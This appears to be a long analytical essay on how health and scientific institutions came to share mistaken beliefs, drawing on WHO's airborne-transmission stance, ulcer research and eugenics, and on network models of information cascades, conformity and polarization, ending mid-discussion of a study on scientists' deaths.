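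On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media that Covid-19 was "NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It made an exception for a few medical procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe, and recommended that health workers wear close-fitting respirators only for those. In July, 239 scientists signed a letter asking health agencies to recognise airborne spread. In a brief that month, the WHO accepted that such spread was possible but called it unlikely, and repeated the 5-micron boundary.

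WHO then changed its position in small steps. In November 2020 it began to promote ventilation, which makes sense only if the virus is in the air. On 30 April 2021 it said that transmission through aerosols, or fine floating particles, was important, but did not use the word "airborne". In December 2021 it used that word on one page of its website. The CDC also changed its position gradually. In September 2020 it posted a statement accepting airborne spread but removed it three days later. In May 2021 it acknowledged that inhaling aerosols was an important route of infection.

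Health authorities set different distancing rules but gave the same explanation for them, that infectious droplets soon fall to the ground. WHO told people to stay 1 metre apart, Australia 1.5 metres, and the United States, Canada and the UK 2 metres. Their disagreement about the right distance could have made it look as if they had examined the question independently.

In April 2024 WHO published its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens*, after discussing the terms with several other health agencies, including the CDC. The report replaces "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles", which come in a continuous range of sizes with no cut-off. Its account of what went wrong is milder. According to a summary of the report, different disciplines had used words such as "airborne" in different ways, which may have caused confusion.

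Different uses of the word "airborne" explain part of the disagreement, since many doctors reserved it for infections that travel long distances. They do not explain why WHO advised most health workers that they did not need respirators. Jimenez and colleagues offer harsher explanations, including the cost of respirators and ventilation and the embarrassment of retracting a public statement. Several of them had argued publicly for airborne spread in 2020, so their guesses about their opponents' motives deserve more caution than their physics. Randall and colleagues add that WHO's committee on infection control had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission.

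The old claim that respiratory viruses hardly ever spread through the air was clearly mistaken, but nobody has shown that airborne spread is the main route for all respiratory infections. Wang and colleagues, in *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses*, suggest only that it may be the main route for several of them.

### Ulcers and the stomach bacterium

A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the intestine. From 1910 doctors had a slogan for it, "no acid, no ulcer", and their treatments aimed to reduce acid. The acid theory became more persuasive after 1943, when the American surgeon Lester Dragstedt seemed to get good results by cutting the nerve that controls acid production. Doctors also blamed stress, particularly when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

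In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. He found no bacteria, but he had used a common stain that does not show spiral bacteria well. Freedberg and Barron had recommended a silver stain in a 1940 paper, which Palmer cited.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) found little research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers before Palmer's study. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely included them in a list. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145. Palmer's study is nevertheless usually said to have ended research on bacteria for a generation, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman has used it as an example of how bad results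 can spread too quickly through a well-connected field.

Their sample includes only papers in English, mostly American, and many were indexed automatically, so it may have missed some work on bacteria. But the gap between 4 and 145 is hard to explain that way. Earlier researchers had already damaged the bacterial theory's credibility. Edward Rosenow, for example, blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and others could not repeat his results. Palmer probably discouraged people from returning to the idea later, but he can't have been the main reason doctors gave it up.

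In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren began noticing curved bacteria in stomach samples. He and Barry Marshall reported them in 1983 and linked them to ulcers the following year. The bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, lives in the stomach lining despite the acid.

Earlier researchers had seen bacteria in ulcerated stomachs and assumed that they had moved into tissue that was already damaged. To test whether the bacteria caused the ulcers, doctors had to kill them and see whether the ulcers stayed away. In a 1993 trial, Hentschel and colleagues in Austria gave patients with recurrent ulcers an acid-reducing drug, either with two antibiotics or with a placebo. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 8% of those who took the antibiotics and 86% of those who took the placebo. Acid-reducing drugs could heal an ulcer, but it usually came back if the infection remained.

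In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked an independent panel to assess the evidence. The panel's main finding, published in NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease*, was that ulcer patients infected with *H. pylori* need antibiotics as well as acid-reducing drugs, whether the ulcer is their first or a recurrence. Doctors had been wrong about the main cause of most ulcers, but they were right that acid contributes to the damage.

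### Was the resistance to Warren and Marshall so stubborn?

Only about ten years passed between the first reports and the NIH statement, though popular accounts describe two outsiders whom the profession ignored for years. In that time researchers had to learn to grow and detect the bacterium, find combinations of drugs that could kill it, and follow patients long enough to see whether their ulcers returned. They also had to explain why most infected people never get an ulcer. Doctors had good reason to be sceptical in 1984, but little reason remained by 1993 for those who had read the trials.

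Some of the delay was still avoidable. BioWorld, a trade publication, reported in 1994 that the panel had relied on data that had "long been available". But the profession deserves more criticism for dropping the bacterial theory, which hardly anyone investigated in the decades before 1983, than for taking a few years to adopt Warren and Marshall's findings.

### What the authorities had in common

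In each case, a check that took fairly little work could have raised serious doubts much earlier. The check for infant sleep was to combine two small studies, for airborne infection to look up Wells's 1934 papers, and for ulcers to repeat Palmer's work with a silver stain. None of these required a new instrument, whereas geologists had to wait for magnetic surveys of the sea floor. But only someone who already doubted the accepted answer would have seen a reason to do these checks.

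The authorities went wrong in different ways, though. The evidence against front sleeping was scattered and no single piece of it looked decisive, and those who recommended it did not all rely on one bad study. The 5-micron error is much more like newspapers printing one agency's story, because health bodies repeated the number without knowing where it came from. Palmer's study is the weakest of the three examples because most researchers had lost interest before he published, although it looks like the clearest case of a single result misleading everyone.

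Ordinary experience also made it hard for the authorities to notice their mistakes. Patients felt better when doctors reduced their acid. People who kept their distance caught fewer infections, as they would under either theory. Babies slept longer on their fronts, and even at the rates of the 1980s, SIDS killed only a few in every thousand, so a family doctor could recommend that position for years without seeing a death that seemed to count against it.

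## How do separate institutions come to make the same mistake?

Separate institutions can make the same mistake because a common source, such as a textbook or a dataset, misled them all, or because they influenced one another. Historians can often trace a common source through letters, citations and accounts. Influence leaves fewer records, so economists and philosophers have mostly studied it with simplified mathematical models. These models show how a group could go wrong, but researchers still have to check whether a particular group did go wrong that way.

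### Shared training

British geneticists disagreed about how much heredity determines what people become, and Aylward and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to where they had studied. William Bateson and Reginald Punnett made Cambridge the first centre of genetics, and their version of Mendel's theory left little room for the environment. Punnett ended his early textbook, *Mendelism*, by comparing education to manure given to peas, which does nothing for the plants' offspring. R. A. Fisher arrived in Cambridge in 1909, studied Bateson's and Punnett's books, and gave a paper on heredity to the university's eugenics society as an undergraduate.

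The Oxford biologist W. F. R. Weldon had been a brilliant critic of this theory. He emphasised that heredity and environment interact in complicated ways as an organism develops. He died in 1906, but younger colleagues went on teaching his view. One of them, E. S. Goodrich, taught that a visible characteristic is always both inherited and acquired. J. B. S. Haldane attended his lectures, and Julian Huxley also studied at Oxford. Haldane later turned the lesson into a general principle, that nobody can know without testing whether a change of environment will widen, narrow or reverse a difference.

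This is fairly good evidence that training affected what these men believed about heredity, but weaker evidence that it affected their politics. Oxford had its own eugenics society from 1913, with Haldane on the founding council, and Huxley later campaigned for sterilisation. Bateson refused to join the eugenicists, although he had done more than anyone to establish the Cambridge theory. The comparison also covers only a few people, and Fisher may have liked the Cambridge books partly because eugenics already attracted him.

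The formula for the effective number of judges can be used to estimate how much a second school of thought adds. In an invented example, the errors of two geneticists correlate at 0.5 if they had the same teachers and at 0 if they did not. Twenty geneticists from one school are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and ten from each of two schools are equivalent to 3.6. Hiring more graduates of the same two schools cannot raise this number above 4, but hiring a few from a third school would increase it substantially.

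### Shared money and data

Private American philanthropy paid for much of the research on eugenics. Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, financed Charles Davenport's Eugenics Record Office when it opened in 1910, and the Carnegie Institution of Washington later took it over. The Rockefeller Foundation supported research on heredity in Germany, including at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology in Berlin and at Ernst Rüdin's psychiatric institute in Munich. Rüdin later co-wrote the official commentary on Germany's 1933 sterilisation law.

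The money did not necessarily create the beliefs. Davenport and Rüdin were eugenicists before these foundations supported them, and the Carnegie Institution also paid for research that challenged a consensus, such as Alexander du Toit's on continental drift. Money had a clearer effect on which research survived. The Carnegie Institution kept the Eugenics Record Office open for sixteen years after geneticists had told its president how poor the work was. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner have modelled a similar effect, in which a company changes a field's conclusions, without anyone having to be dishonest, just by funding scientists whose methods already favour it.

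Fisher's early career shows how an institution's money can help someone who already shares its views become a leading expert. During the First World War he was a schoolteacher, and Leonard Darwin, the president of the Eugenics Education Society, wanted to keep him involved. Darwin offered him £100 a year and his weekly train fare to London for about a quarter of his working time. Fisher was already a committed eugenicist, so the salary was not the reason for his views. He used the society's offices to write his famous 1918 paper on the resemblance between relatives, and in the 1920s the society relied on his authority in its campaign for sterilisation.

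Shared data can be harder to notice than shared funding. Punnett and Fisher both relied on Henry Goddard's flawed research, but because they argued in print about how fast sterilisation could work, readers might have thought they had studied the matter separately.

Even sound data can mislead people who see only some of it. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated scientists who tested two options and honestly shared their results. The simulated policy makers did no research. They heard from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passed on only genuine results that favoured the worse option. In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% confident in the better option while the policy makers became nearly certain of the worse one.

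Suppose six out of ten equally good studies favour the better of two treatments. Someone who reads all ten will probably choose correctly. But a legislator who follows two of the researchers who got the right answer, and is then sent the four contrary studies, will see four studies for the worse treatment and two for the better one. In the simulations, policy makers who followed more scientists were harder to mislead.

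Weatherall and colleagues modeled how the tobacco industry promoted research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Unlike the tobacco companies, eugenicists generally believed what they distributed. But a biased selection of results misinforms readers whether or not the sender is sincere. Weatherall and colleagues also found that even journalists who try to report both sides fairly can have much the same effect as a propagandist.

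### Deference to experts

Few legislators or doctors could check claims about heredity for themselves, so they deferred to people who seemed qualified, accepting their claims without assessing the grounds for them. Everyone has to defer to others on most subjects, but deference allows one group's mistake to spread to many others.

In *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that people with ordinary morals could support coercive eugenics because they deferred to experts who endorsed false factual beliefs. In a 2020 online discussion of the article, one participant summarised Buchanan as saying that supporters of eugenics did consider people's rights, but discounted them for bogus reasons given by bogus experts.

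The US Supreme Court's 1927 ruling on Carrie Buck fits this account well. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilisation. Many people who accepted compulsory vaccination might have agreed if they also believed that hereditary feeble-mindedness was spreading. Aylward and colleagues say that testimony from geneticists helped to secure the ruling. British campaigners wanted similar help. The 1927 letter asking geneticists to join the Eugenics Society warned that politicians and doctors would never fully appreciate the importance of heredity without the support of biologists who had studied it.

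Buchanan recommends that philosophers pay more attention to what he calls social moral epistemology, the study of how institutions help or hinder people in forming the beliefs their moral judgements depend on. In the online discussion, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar objected that he could find no argument that doing so would have improved the debate about eugenics. If some research needs extra scrutiny because it is dangerous or biased, someone has to decide which research. One person would choose research on race and intelligence, another arguments for socialism, and either might be wrong.

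This is a strong objection to scrutiny by experts as a remedy, since Fisher sat on Britain's official committee on sterilisation. But it doesn't affect Buchanan's explanation of the original mistake. That explanation has a different weakness. False beliefs about heredity were not enough to make people support sterilisation, since many Catholics held them and still did not support it. Nor were they always necessary, since Sweden's later policy did not depend on them. Buchanan's explanation works best for people who would have objected if they had known the facts, and it is hard to know how many there were.

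### Information cascades

Institutions can also mislead one another when none is biased and each has its own evidence. In 1992 the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how this happens in an information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices instead of using their own evidence. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) credits another economist, Abhijit Banerjee, with first pointing out the problem, also in 1992.

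Suppose health authorities decide one after another whether to recommend a treatment. Before any studies, the treatment is as likely to be good as bad. Each authority has done its own study, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier authorities decided but not what their studies found.

The first authority follows its own study, so it is right 70% of the time. If the second authority's study agrees with the first authority's decision, it makes the same decision. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin. Both authorities are therefore right with probability

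0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595

and both are wrong with probability

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195

They disagree in the remaining 21% of cases.

A third authority might see two decisions in favour of the treatment but have a study against it. Its study cancels out the first authority's study, which leaves only the second authority's decision as evidence. That decision favours the treatment, but only weakly, because it might have come from a coin toss. The third authority therefore recommends the treatment whatever its own study found. The fourth authority knows this, so it learns nothing from the third one's decision and is in the same position as the third was, as is every authority after it.

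If the first two disagree, the second must have had a study that contradicted the first, so their evidence cancels out and the third authority starts again as if it were the first. This can't go on for long. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten authorities is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%. In the end, the authorities settle on the wrong answer with probability

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595)

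which is about 25%, however many of them there are.

In this model, even a thousand authorities are right only 75% of the time. The majority vote of three independent authorities would be right 78% of the time. An observer who sees a thousand unanimous decisions should put the odds that they are right at about 3 to 1, because all the useful evidence came from the two authorities that started the cascade.

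A cascade is also easy to break. If someone publishes one contrary study of ordinary quality, the odds fall from about 3:1 to about 1.3:1. The next authority will then follow its own study again, because a second contrary study would be enough to change its mind. If all the authorities had published their studies instead of just their decisions, the cascade would not have started.

The long-lived belief that humans have 48 chromosomes resembles a cascade in one respect. Eva Hansen-Melander and her colleagues put aside their counts of 46, so nobody else could learn from them. But the cascade model doesn't explain why other researchers misread the pictures they published.

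### Giving up the better theory too early

Scientists usually share their data, and this ought to protect them from cascades, but even a group that shares everything can give up on the better of two theories if its members learn about a theory only when one of them works on it.

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each researcher works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it.

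Each of these results had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Together they multiply the odds that the new treatment is better by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. Once the researchers have shared their results, even the most optimistic of them has lowered her probability that it is better from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. This isn't rare, since two such results have a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of occurring when the new treatment is better. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

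To see whether this happens more generally, Zollman used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Simulated researchers choose between an option that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often. They know only that the new option is either slightly better or slightly worse. In every round, each researcher tests the option she favours, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to. The simulation ends when everyone has given up on the new option, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure it is better.

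He ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of several networks. Researchers in a ring, who each saw the results of only two neighbours, found the better option more often than researchers who all saw one another's results, but they took much longer. Across all networks of six researchers, success rates lay between 80% and 90%, and the average time to success ranged from over 200 rounds to nearly 1,400. Groups with few links succeeded more often because a run of unlucky results affected only part of the group. The others kept testing the new option, and their results could eventually persuade everyone to return to it.

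However, Zollman's new option worked 50.1% of the time, against 50% for the old one. With such a small difference, a researcher who tests the new option 1,000 times will get results that make it look worse than the old one nearly half the time. If the new option worked 52.5% of the time, this would happen in only about one in twenty sets of 1,000 tests.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the ring's advantage depended heavily on how much better the new option was. In repeat simulations with ten researchers, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable than the fully connected group when the new option worked 51% of the time. From 52.5% upwards, the two were equally reliable. Larger groups also gained little from having fewer links. With 100 researchers and a new option that worked 50.1% of the time, as in the original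 simulations, the ring succeeded 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20.

So it would be a mistake to conclude that scientists should talk to one another less. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better ways to avoid settling on a bad theory, such as having some researchers keep testing an unpopular option, or demanding more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. These methods maintain a variety of approaches without hiding evidence from anyone, but they can also delay agreement for too long. In Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), simulated scientists kept exploring different options if they had either limited information or extreme initial beliefs, but with both they never agreed. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* also warns that a community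 can do harm by taking too long to agree on a successful theory.

The best-known historical example of this model is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, but the history Radomski and colleagues uncovered only partly fits it. Hardly anyone looked for bacteria, so there was little chance of finding evidence for them. Continental drift better illustrates how separate groups can preserve an idea, since it survived among geologists in South Africa and Tasmania.

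### Conformity

The researchers in these models always act on what they believe, but to avoid standing out, real people may hide their opinions or go along with a practice they think is wrong. In the early 1700s Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat, had her son variolated in Turkey. Variolation meant putting pus from a smallpox sore into a scratch, which usually caused a mild illness and then gave protection. Her physician, Charles Maitland, had overseen the procedure and knew that it worked, but back in England he hesitated to do it in front of other doctors.

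Weatherall and O'Connor added pressure to conform to the Bala-Goyal model. Each simulated researcher scores an option by how often she expects it to work, plus k for every neighbour who chose it in the last round and minus k for every neighbour who did not. The better option worked 55% of the time and the other 50%, a difference of 0.05. Suppose one more neighbour chose the worse option than the better one. If k is 0.0005, this shifts the comparison towards the worse option by 0.001, which hardly matters. If k is 0.1, the shift is 0.2, four times the real difference between the options.

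In groups of ten researchers, everyone ended up choosing the better option 96% of the time when k was 0.0005, but only 55% of the time when k was 0.1, which is close to the result of a coin toss. With stronger pressure to conform (k = 0.5) and more options, the groups did no better than chance. They settled on the best of three options 34% of the time, the best of four 25% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time. With no pressure to conform, they found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

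In some of these simulations, everyone chose the worse option even though some believed the other was better. An outsider would have seen a consensus that did not exist. American geneticists gave a similar impression by criticising Davenport's work mostly in private. We can't be sure that they kept quiet to conform, since some may have thought they had more important work to do.

Conformity did less damage in the simulations when the better option was much better, partly because people then lost more by going along with the group. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that this may explain why nineteenth-century doctors could ignore Ignaz Semmelweis. He had shown in Vienna that fewer women died in childbirth if doctors washed their hands, but doctors who ignored him did not die as a result. In eugenics, likewise, people on committees that recommended sterilisation were very unlikely to be sterilised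 themselves.

Conformity and cascades can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. People in a cascade copy others who might know something they don't, and will stop if they see good enough evidence. People who want to fit in may already have the evidence, but they need to be able to act on it without suffering too much as a result.

We can't use these simulations to estimate how often conformity misleads real scientists, because nobody knows what value of k would describe them. Weatherall and O'Connor also note that copying the majority can help people who have no other way to share what they know. But in their model, conformity made groups less accurate under nearly all the conditions they tried.

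### Distrust between rivals

People can also fail to correct an error because they don't trust the critics. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) changed the Bala-Goyal model so that researchers treat evidence as less reliable when it comes from someone who disagrees with them. This is often sensible, since a person who is wrong about one thing may be careless about others. But it can split a community into two groups that hold opposite beliefs and stop learning from each other.

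Their main example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Most doctors think it doesn't, and point to trials in which longer treatment did not help. A minority prescribe long courses and point to studies in which infected monkeys still tested positive after intense treatment. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each suspects the other of incompetence or bias.

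The same kind of distrust may explain why competition did so little to correct the early Mendelians' claims about feeble-mindedness. Karl Pearson's laboratory had a reason to criticise the Mendelians because they were rivals, but that rivalry also gave the Mendelians a reason to ignore the criticism.

### Do scientists in these models need more than one theory?

The models described so far treat science as a choice between options with different success rates. Real theories also explain things, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that people often notice a theory's failures only when they compare it with a rival. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, built a model that can represent this. Some of their simulated scientists hold two theories at once, and track what each theory predicts separately from how strongly they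 favour it. Others have only one set of estimates about the world.

The two theories come from eighteenth-century chemistry. In one, burning things lose a substance called phlogiston, so they should get lighter. In the other, they take in oxygen and should get heavier. In one experiment, eight scientists could observe only changes in weight, and eight could observe only how much gas was absorbed. The weight increased, as the oxygen theory predicted, but both theories predicted the gas absorption equally well. When the scientists shared only their predictions under each theory, the weight group came to favour oxygen and the gas group came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

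In another experiment, every scientist at first saw evidence for phlogiston, and then the evidence changed. Four scientists could see the change clearly and twenty only faintly. The twenty became nearly certain of the oxygen theory if the others shared how strongly they favoured it. If the others shared only predictions, the twenty changed their minds more slowly than if nobody had communicated.

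Hallgren and colleagues conclude that network models must include scientists who hold several theories. This conclusion is partly built into their model, because a simulated scientist with only one set of estimates cannot switch theories or tell anyone which she favours. The more interesting result is that sharing predictions and sharing verdicts have different effects. But sharing verdicts helped here because the best-informed scientists were right. If they had been wrong, the others would probably have followed them into error, as people do in a cascade. The simulated scientists also could not invent theories or choose their own experiments, and Hallgren and colleagues say their results do not prove that holding several theories leads to more discoveries.

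### Which cases fit which mechanisms

Most historical errors had several causes, so the cases in the table illustrate a mechanism without proving that it was decisive.

| Mechanism | Historical case | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Cambridge taught Fisher's generation to emphasise heredity over environment | Some Oxford students, who learned otherwise, also supported eugenics |
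| Shared funding | The Carnegie Institution supported the Eugenics Record Office long after hearing that its work was poor | Davenport was already a eugenicist |
| Shared data | Punnett and Fisher both relied on Goddard's research | Both supported eugenics for other reasons too |
| Deference | Geneticists' testimony helped to secure the Supreme Court's 1927 ruling | Holmes might have ruled the same way without it |
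| Information cascade | Hansen-Melander's team set aside its counts of 46 chromosomes | Other researchers published their evidence but misread it |
| Giving up a theory too early | Doctors stopped looking for bacteria as a cause of ulcers | Interest had faded before the best-known negative study |
| Conformity | Geneticists criticised Davenport's work mostly in private | They may have kept quiet for other reasons |
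| Distrust between rivals | Mendelians made little use of the criticism from Pearson's laboratory | Their reasons for ignoring it are partly guesswork |

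## What ended these mistaken consensuses?

The leading American centre of eugenic research lost its funding in 1939, before the Holocaust, while many sterilisation laws lasted into the 1970s. These dates fit poorly with the common belief that eugenics collapsed when the public learned what the Nazis had done. The American Society of Human Genetics' *Facing Our History* (2023), a report on the society's own past, also gives that explanation.

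### The closure of the Eugenics Record Office

The Carnegie Institution heard in 1923 that leading geneticists thought little of the work at Charles Davenport's Eugenics Record Office. It later sent a visiting committee that included L. C. Dunn, a geneticist at Columbia University. According to Allen, the committee first objected that the office relied too much on its fieldworkers' subjective judgements. In a harsher second report, the committee wrote that hardly any publications had used the office's records, but the staff were still spending much of their time and money on "a futile system for indexing" them.

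Allen dates these reviews to 1930 and 1937, but the second probably took place in 1935. Dunn wrote to the institution's president, John Merriam, as a member of the committee on 3 July that year, and an archive catalogue lists a copy of his letter (Dunn, 1935, *Letter (copy) from Dr. L. C. Dunn*). In *L.C. Dunn letter to President Merriam*, he saw no particular advantage in the office's location at Cold Spring Harbor and wrote that university researchers could probably achieve much the same results unless the institution was committed to a programme of its own.

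Davenport retired in June 1934. The DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office* records that the office became the Genetics Record Office on 1 July 1939 and closed on 31 December. That year the Carnegie Institution's new president, Vannevar Bush, withdrew the office's funding and made Davenport's deputy, Harry Laughlin, retire.

Politics probably mattered as well as the quality of the research. Dunn's letter also discussed eugenics in Germany, and he helped scholars escape from the Nazis, according to the American Philosophical Society's *L. C. Dunn*. Laughlin had also become an embarrassment. His report for the New York State Chamber of Commerce recommended cutting immigration quotas by 60%. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Scientists Call on State Commerce Chamber to Repudiate Report on Immigration* describes a public letter, backed by eight eminent scientists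 and historians, that accused him of trying to give scientific support to the "racial myths" behind the brutality of the time.

So what Nazi Germany was doing openly in the 1930s may well have helped to close the office. The scientific objections were much older, but by 1939 the office's founder had gone and the institution had a president who was willing to act on them. Arizona State University's *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)* says that most scientists respected the office until the late 1930s. If so, the poor opinion that Carnegie's advisers gave in private had not spread far.

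### Eugenics after 1945

In *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, Robert Resta, a retired genetic counsellor, and the historian Diane Paul dispute the society's version of events. They point out that eugenic sterilisation continued after the war, and that prominent scientists, including Francis Crick, Linus Pauling and Peter Medawar, were still calling for control of human reproduction in the 1970s.

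The society's own report contains some of the best evidence against the common story. Geneticists founded the society in 1948, partly to restore the credibility of human genetics. Yet nine of its presidents served at some time as directors or presidents of the American Eugenics Society, three of them while president of the genetics society. One of the nine, Franz Kallmann, wanted to sterilise people with schizophrenia and their healthy relatives. Another, Claude Nash Herndon, performed involuntary sterilisations for the state of North Carolina.

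Some scientists thought eugenics had become more urgent. They feared that radiation from weapons and medical equipment would cause more harmful mutations, and that better medicine would let more people live long enough to pass them on. Hermann Muller made this argument in *Our Load of Mutations*, his address as first president of the American Society of Human Genetics. He wanted the 3% of people with the most harmful mutations to choose not to have children. In a 1932 speech, he had attacked the class and racial prejudices of the eugenics movement but called the sterilisation of "imbeciles" unquestionably right.

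Students also kept learning about eugenics. Textbook History, a specialist blog, examined 83 high-school and 43 college biology textbooks published in the United States between 1904 and 1973. Enthusiasm for eugenics in these books peaked between 1925 and 1935, then declined slowly over about thirty years. College textbooks covered it more regularly just after the war than before it. In his college textbook, the Harvard professor Claude Villee was still claiming in 1967 that average intelligence fell with each generation, and he suggested sterilising about 2% of Americans.

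Judging how strongly a textbook promotes eugenics is partly subjective, and the blog is not entirely consistent. One post says every college textbook after the mid-1940s mentioned eugenics, while another on Textbook History says the word began to disappear from them in the late 1950s. Both posts show that eugenics stayed in college textbooks for many years after the war. High-school textbooks dropped it sooner, partly because publishers were cutting back on evolution to avoid offending religious fundamentalists and often removed eugenics along with it.

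There is some evidence for the common story that the Nazis discredited eugenics. The American Eugenics Society had 1,260 members at its peak in the 1930s and only about 400 by the 1960s, and most states reduced or stopped their sterilisations. But the remaining members were mainly scientists and doctors, whereas most of the earlier ones had been wealthy people with no scientific training. If the Nazis did discredit eugenics, they seem to have done so more among the general public than among experts.

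### Four endings at different times

The scientific claims lost support first, though at different times. By the late 1930s, few serious geneticists still believed that a single gene caused feeble-mindedness. The broader belief that the population was getting less intelligent lasted much longer, as Villee's textbook shows.

The name "eugenics" lasted longer than the single-gene theory. The journal *Annals of Eugenics* became *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954, and the American Eugenics Society became the Society for the Study of Social Biology in 1972. The society's aims had also changed by then, as it had largely given up its earlier focus on race and class. But the Eugenics Record Office changed its name only six months before it closed, so the new name can hardly have changed its work much.

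Most of the surviving policies ended in the 1970s and early 1980s. Sweden abolished its sterilisation law in the mid-1970s. In 1977 North Carolina abolished the body that approved its sterilisations, and California repealed its law in 1979. Oregon carried out its last sterilisation under such a law in 1981. North Carolina had sterilised more people after the war than before it. Its welfare officials could nominate people for sterilisation. In the 1960s, 60% of the people it sterilised against their will were Black women.

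It is hardest to say when people stopped considering eugenics morally permissible. The American Society of Human Genetics did not publish a statement condemning coercive limits on reproduction until 1999. Resta and Paul note that until the 1980s, most studies of genetic counselling judged its success by whether fewer disabled children were born or by what parents decided about having children. Some scholars count this as eugenics even when nobody forced the parents. Others reserve the word for control by the state, and by their definition it ended much earlier.

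### Why did the laws last so long?

Better genetics can explain why scientists abandoned the single-gene theory, but not why governments waited another forty years to repeal their laws. Some of these, such as Sweden's 1941 law, did not depend on genetics.

Moral revulsion at Nazi crimes, as an explanation, has the same problem with dates. It helped discredit the racial side of eugenics, and in 1951 Dunn co-wrote a UNESCO statement that rejected scientific justifications for racism. But people could condemn the Nazis without learning which of their own assumptions was wrong, and could still believe that their own country's programme was different because it was democratic, medical or not based on race.

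In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the US Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders, largely because it treated similar crimes differently, exposing thieves to sterilisation but not embezzlers. But the court left its 1927 ruling on Carrie Buck in place, so states could continue to sterilise people in institutions.

The rights movements of the 1960s and 1970s fit the dates better. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the consent form with an X. The family sued, and in 1974 a federal judge barred the use of federal money to sterilise children or adults who could not legally consent. No state eugenics board had ordered these operations, but the case made the question of consent hard to avoid. Anyone who accepted that sterilisation required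 free consent could reject compulsory sterilisation without settling whether feeble-mindedness was hereditary.

The timing doesn't prove that these movements ended the laws, and the movements may sometimes have provoked officials. The American Society of Human Genetics cites scholars who think the growing civil rights movement was one reason North Carolina sterilised more Black women. Still, a change in beliefs about consent is most plausibly the main reason the laws ended, because it would have undermined them however governments justified them.

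Generational change seems less important. Laughlin died in 1943 and Davenport in 1944, about thirty years before most of the remaining programmes ended. Younger people such as Herndon and Villee had taken up their cause.

### Does science advance when its leaders die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents are persuaded. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. They died between 1975 and 2003, while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

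The economists identified the small subfields each scientist had worked in. They took papers on which the scientist was the last author, usually the head of the laboratory in the life sciences, and used an algorithm to find other papers on the same subject. This gave 3,076 subfields that lost a star. They matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive, and compared how the number of papers changed in each group after the death. They excluded the star's own papers, so the results do not simply reflect the loss of that person's output.

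Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had previously written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance.

"Rose" here means rose relative to the comparison subfields, as research in both groups tended to decline after the date of the death. For example, if other scientists' papers fell from 10 a year to 8 in the comparison subfields, but only to 8.7 in those that had lost a star, this would count as a rise of almost 9%.

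Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Their papers were unusually influential. The number of papers that later ranked among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter hardly changed.

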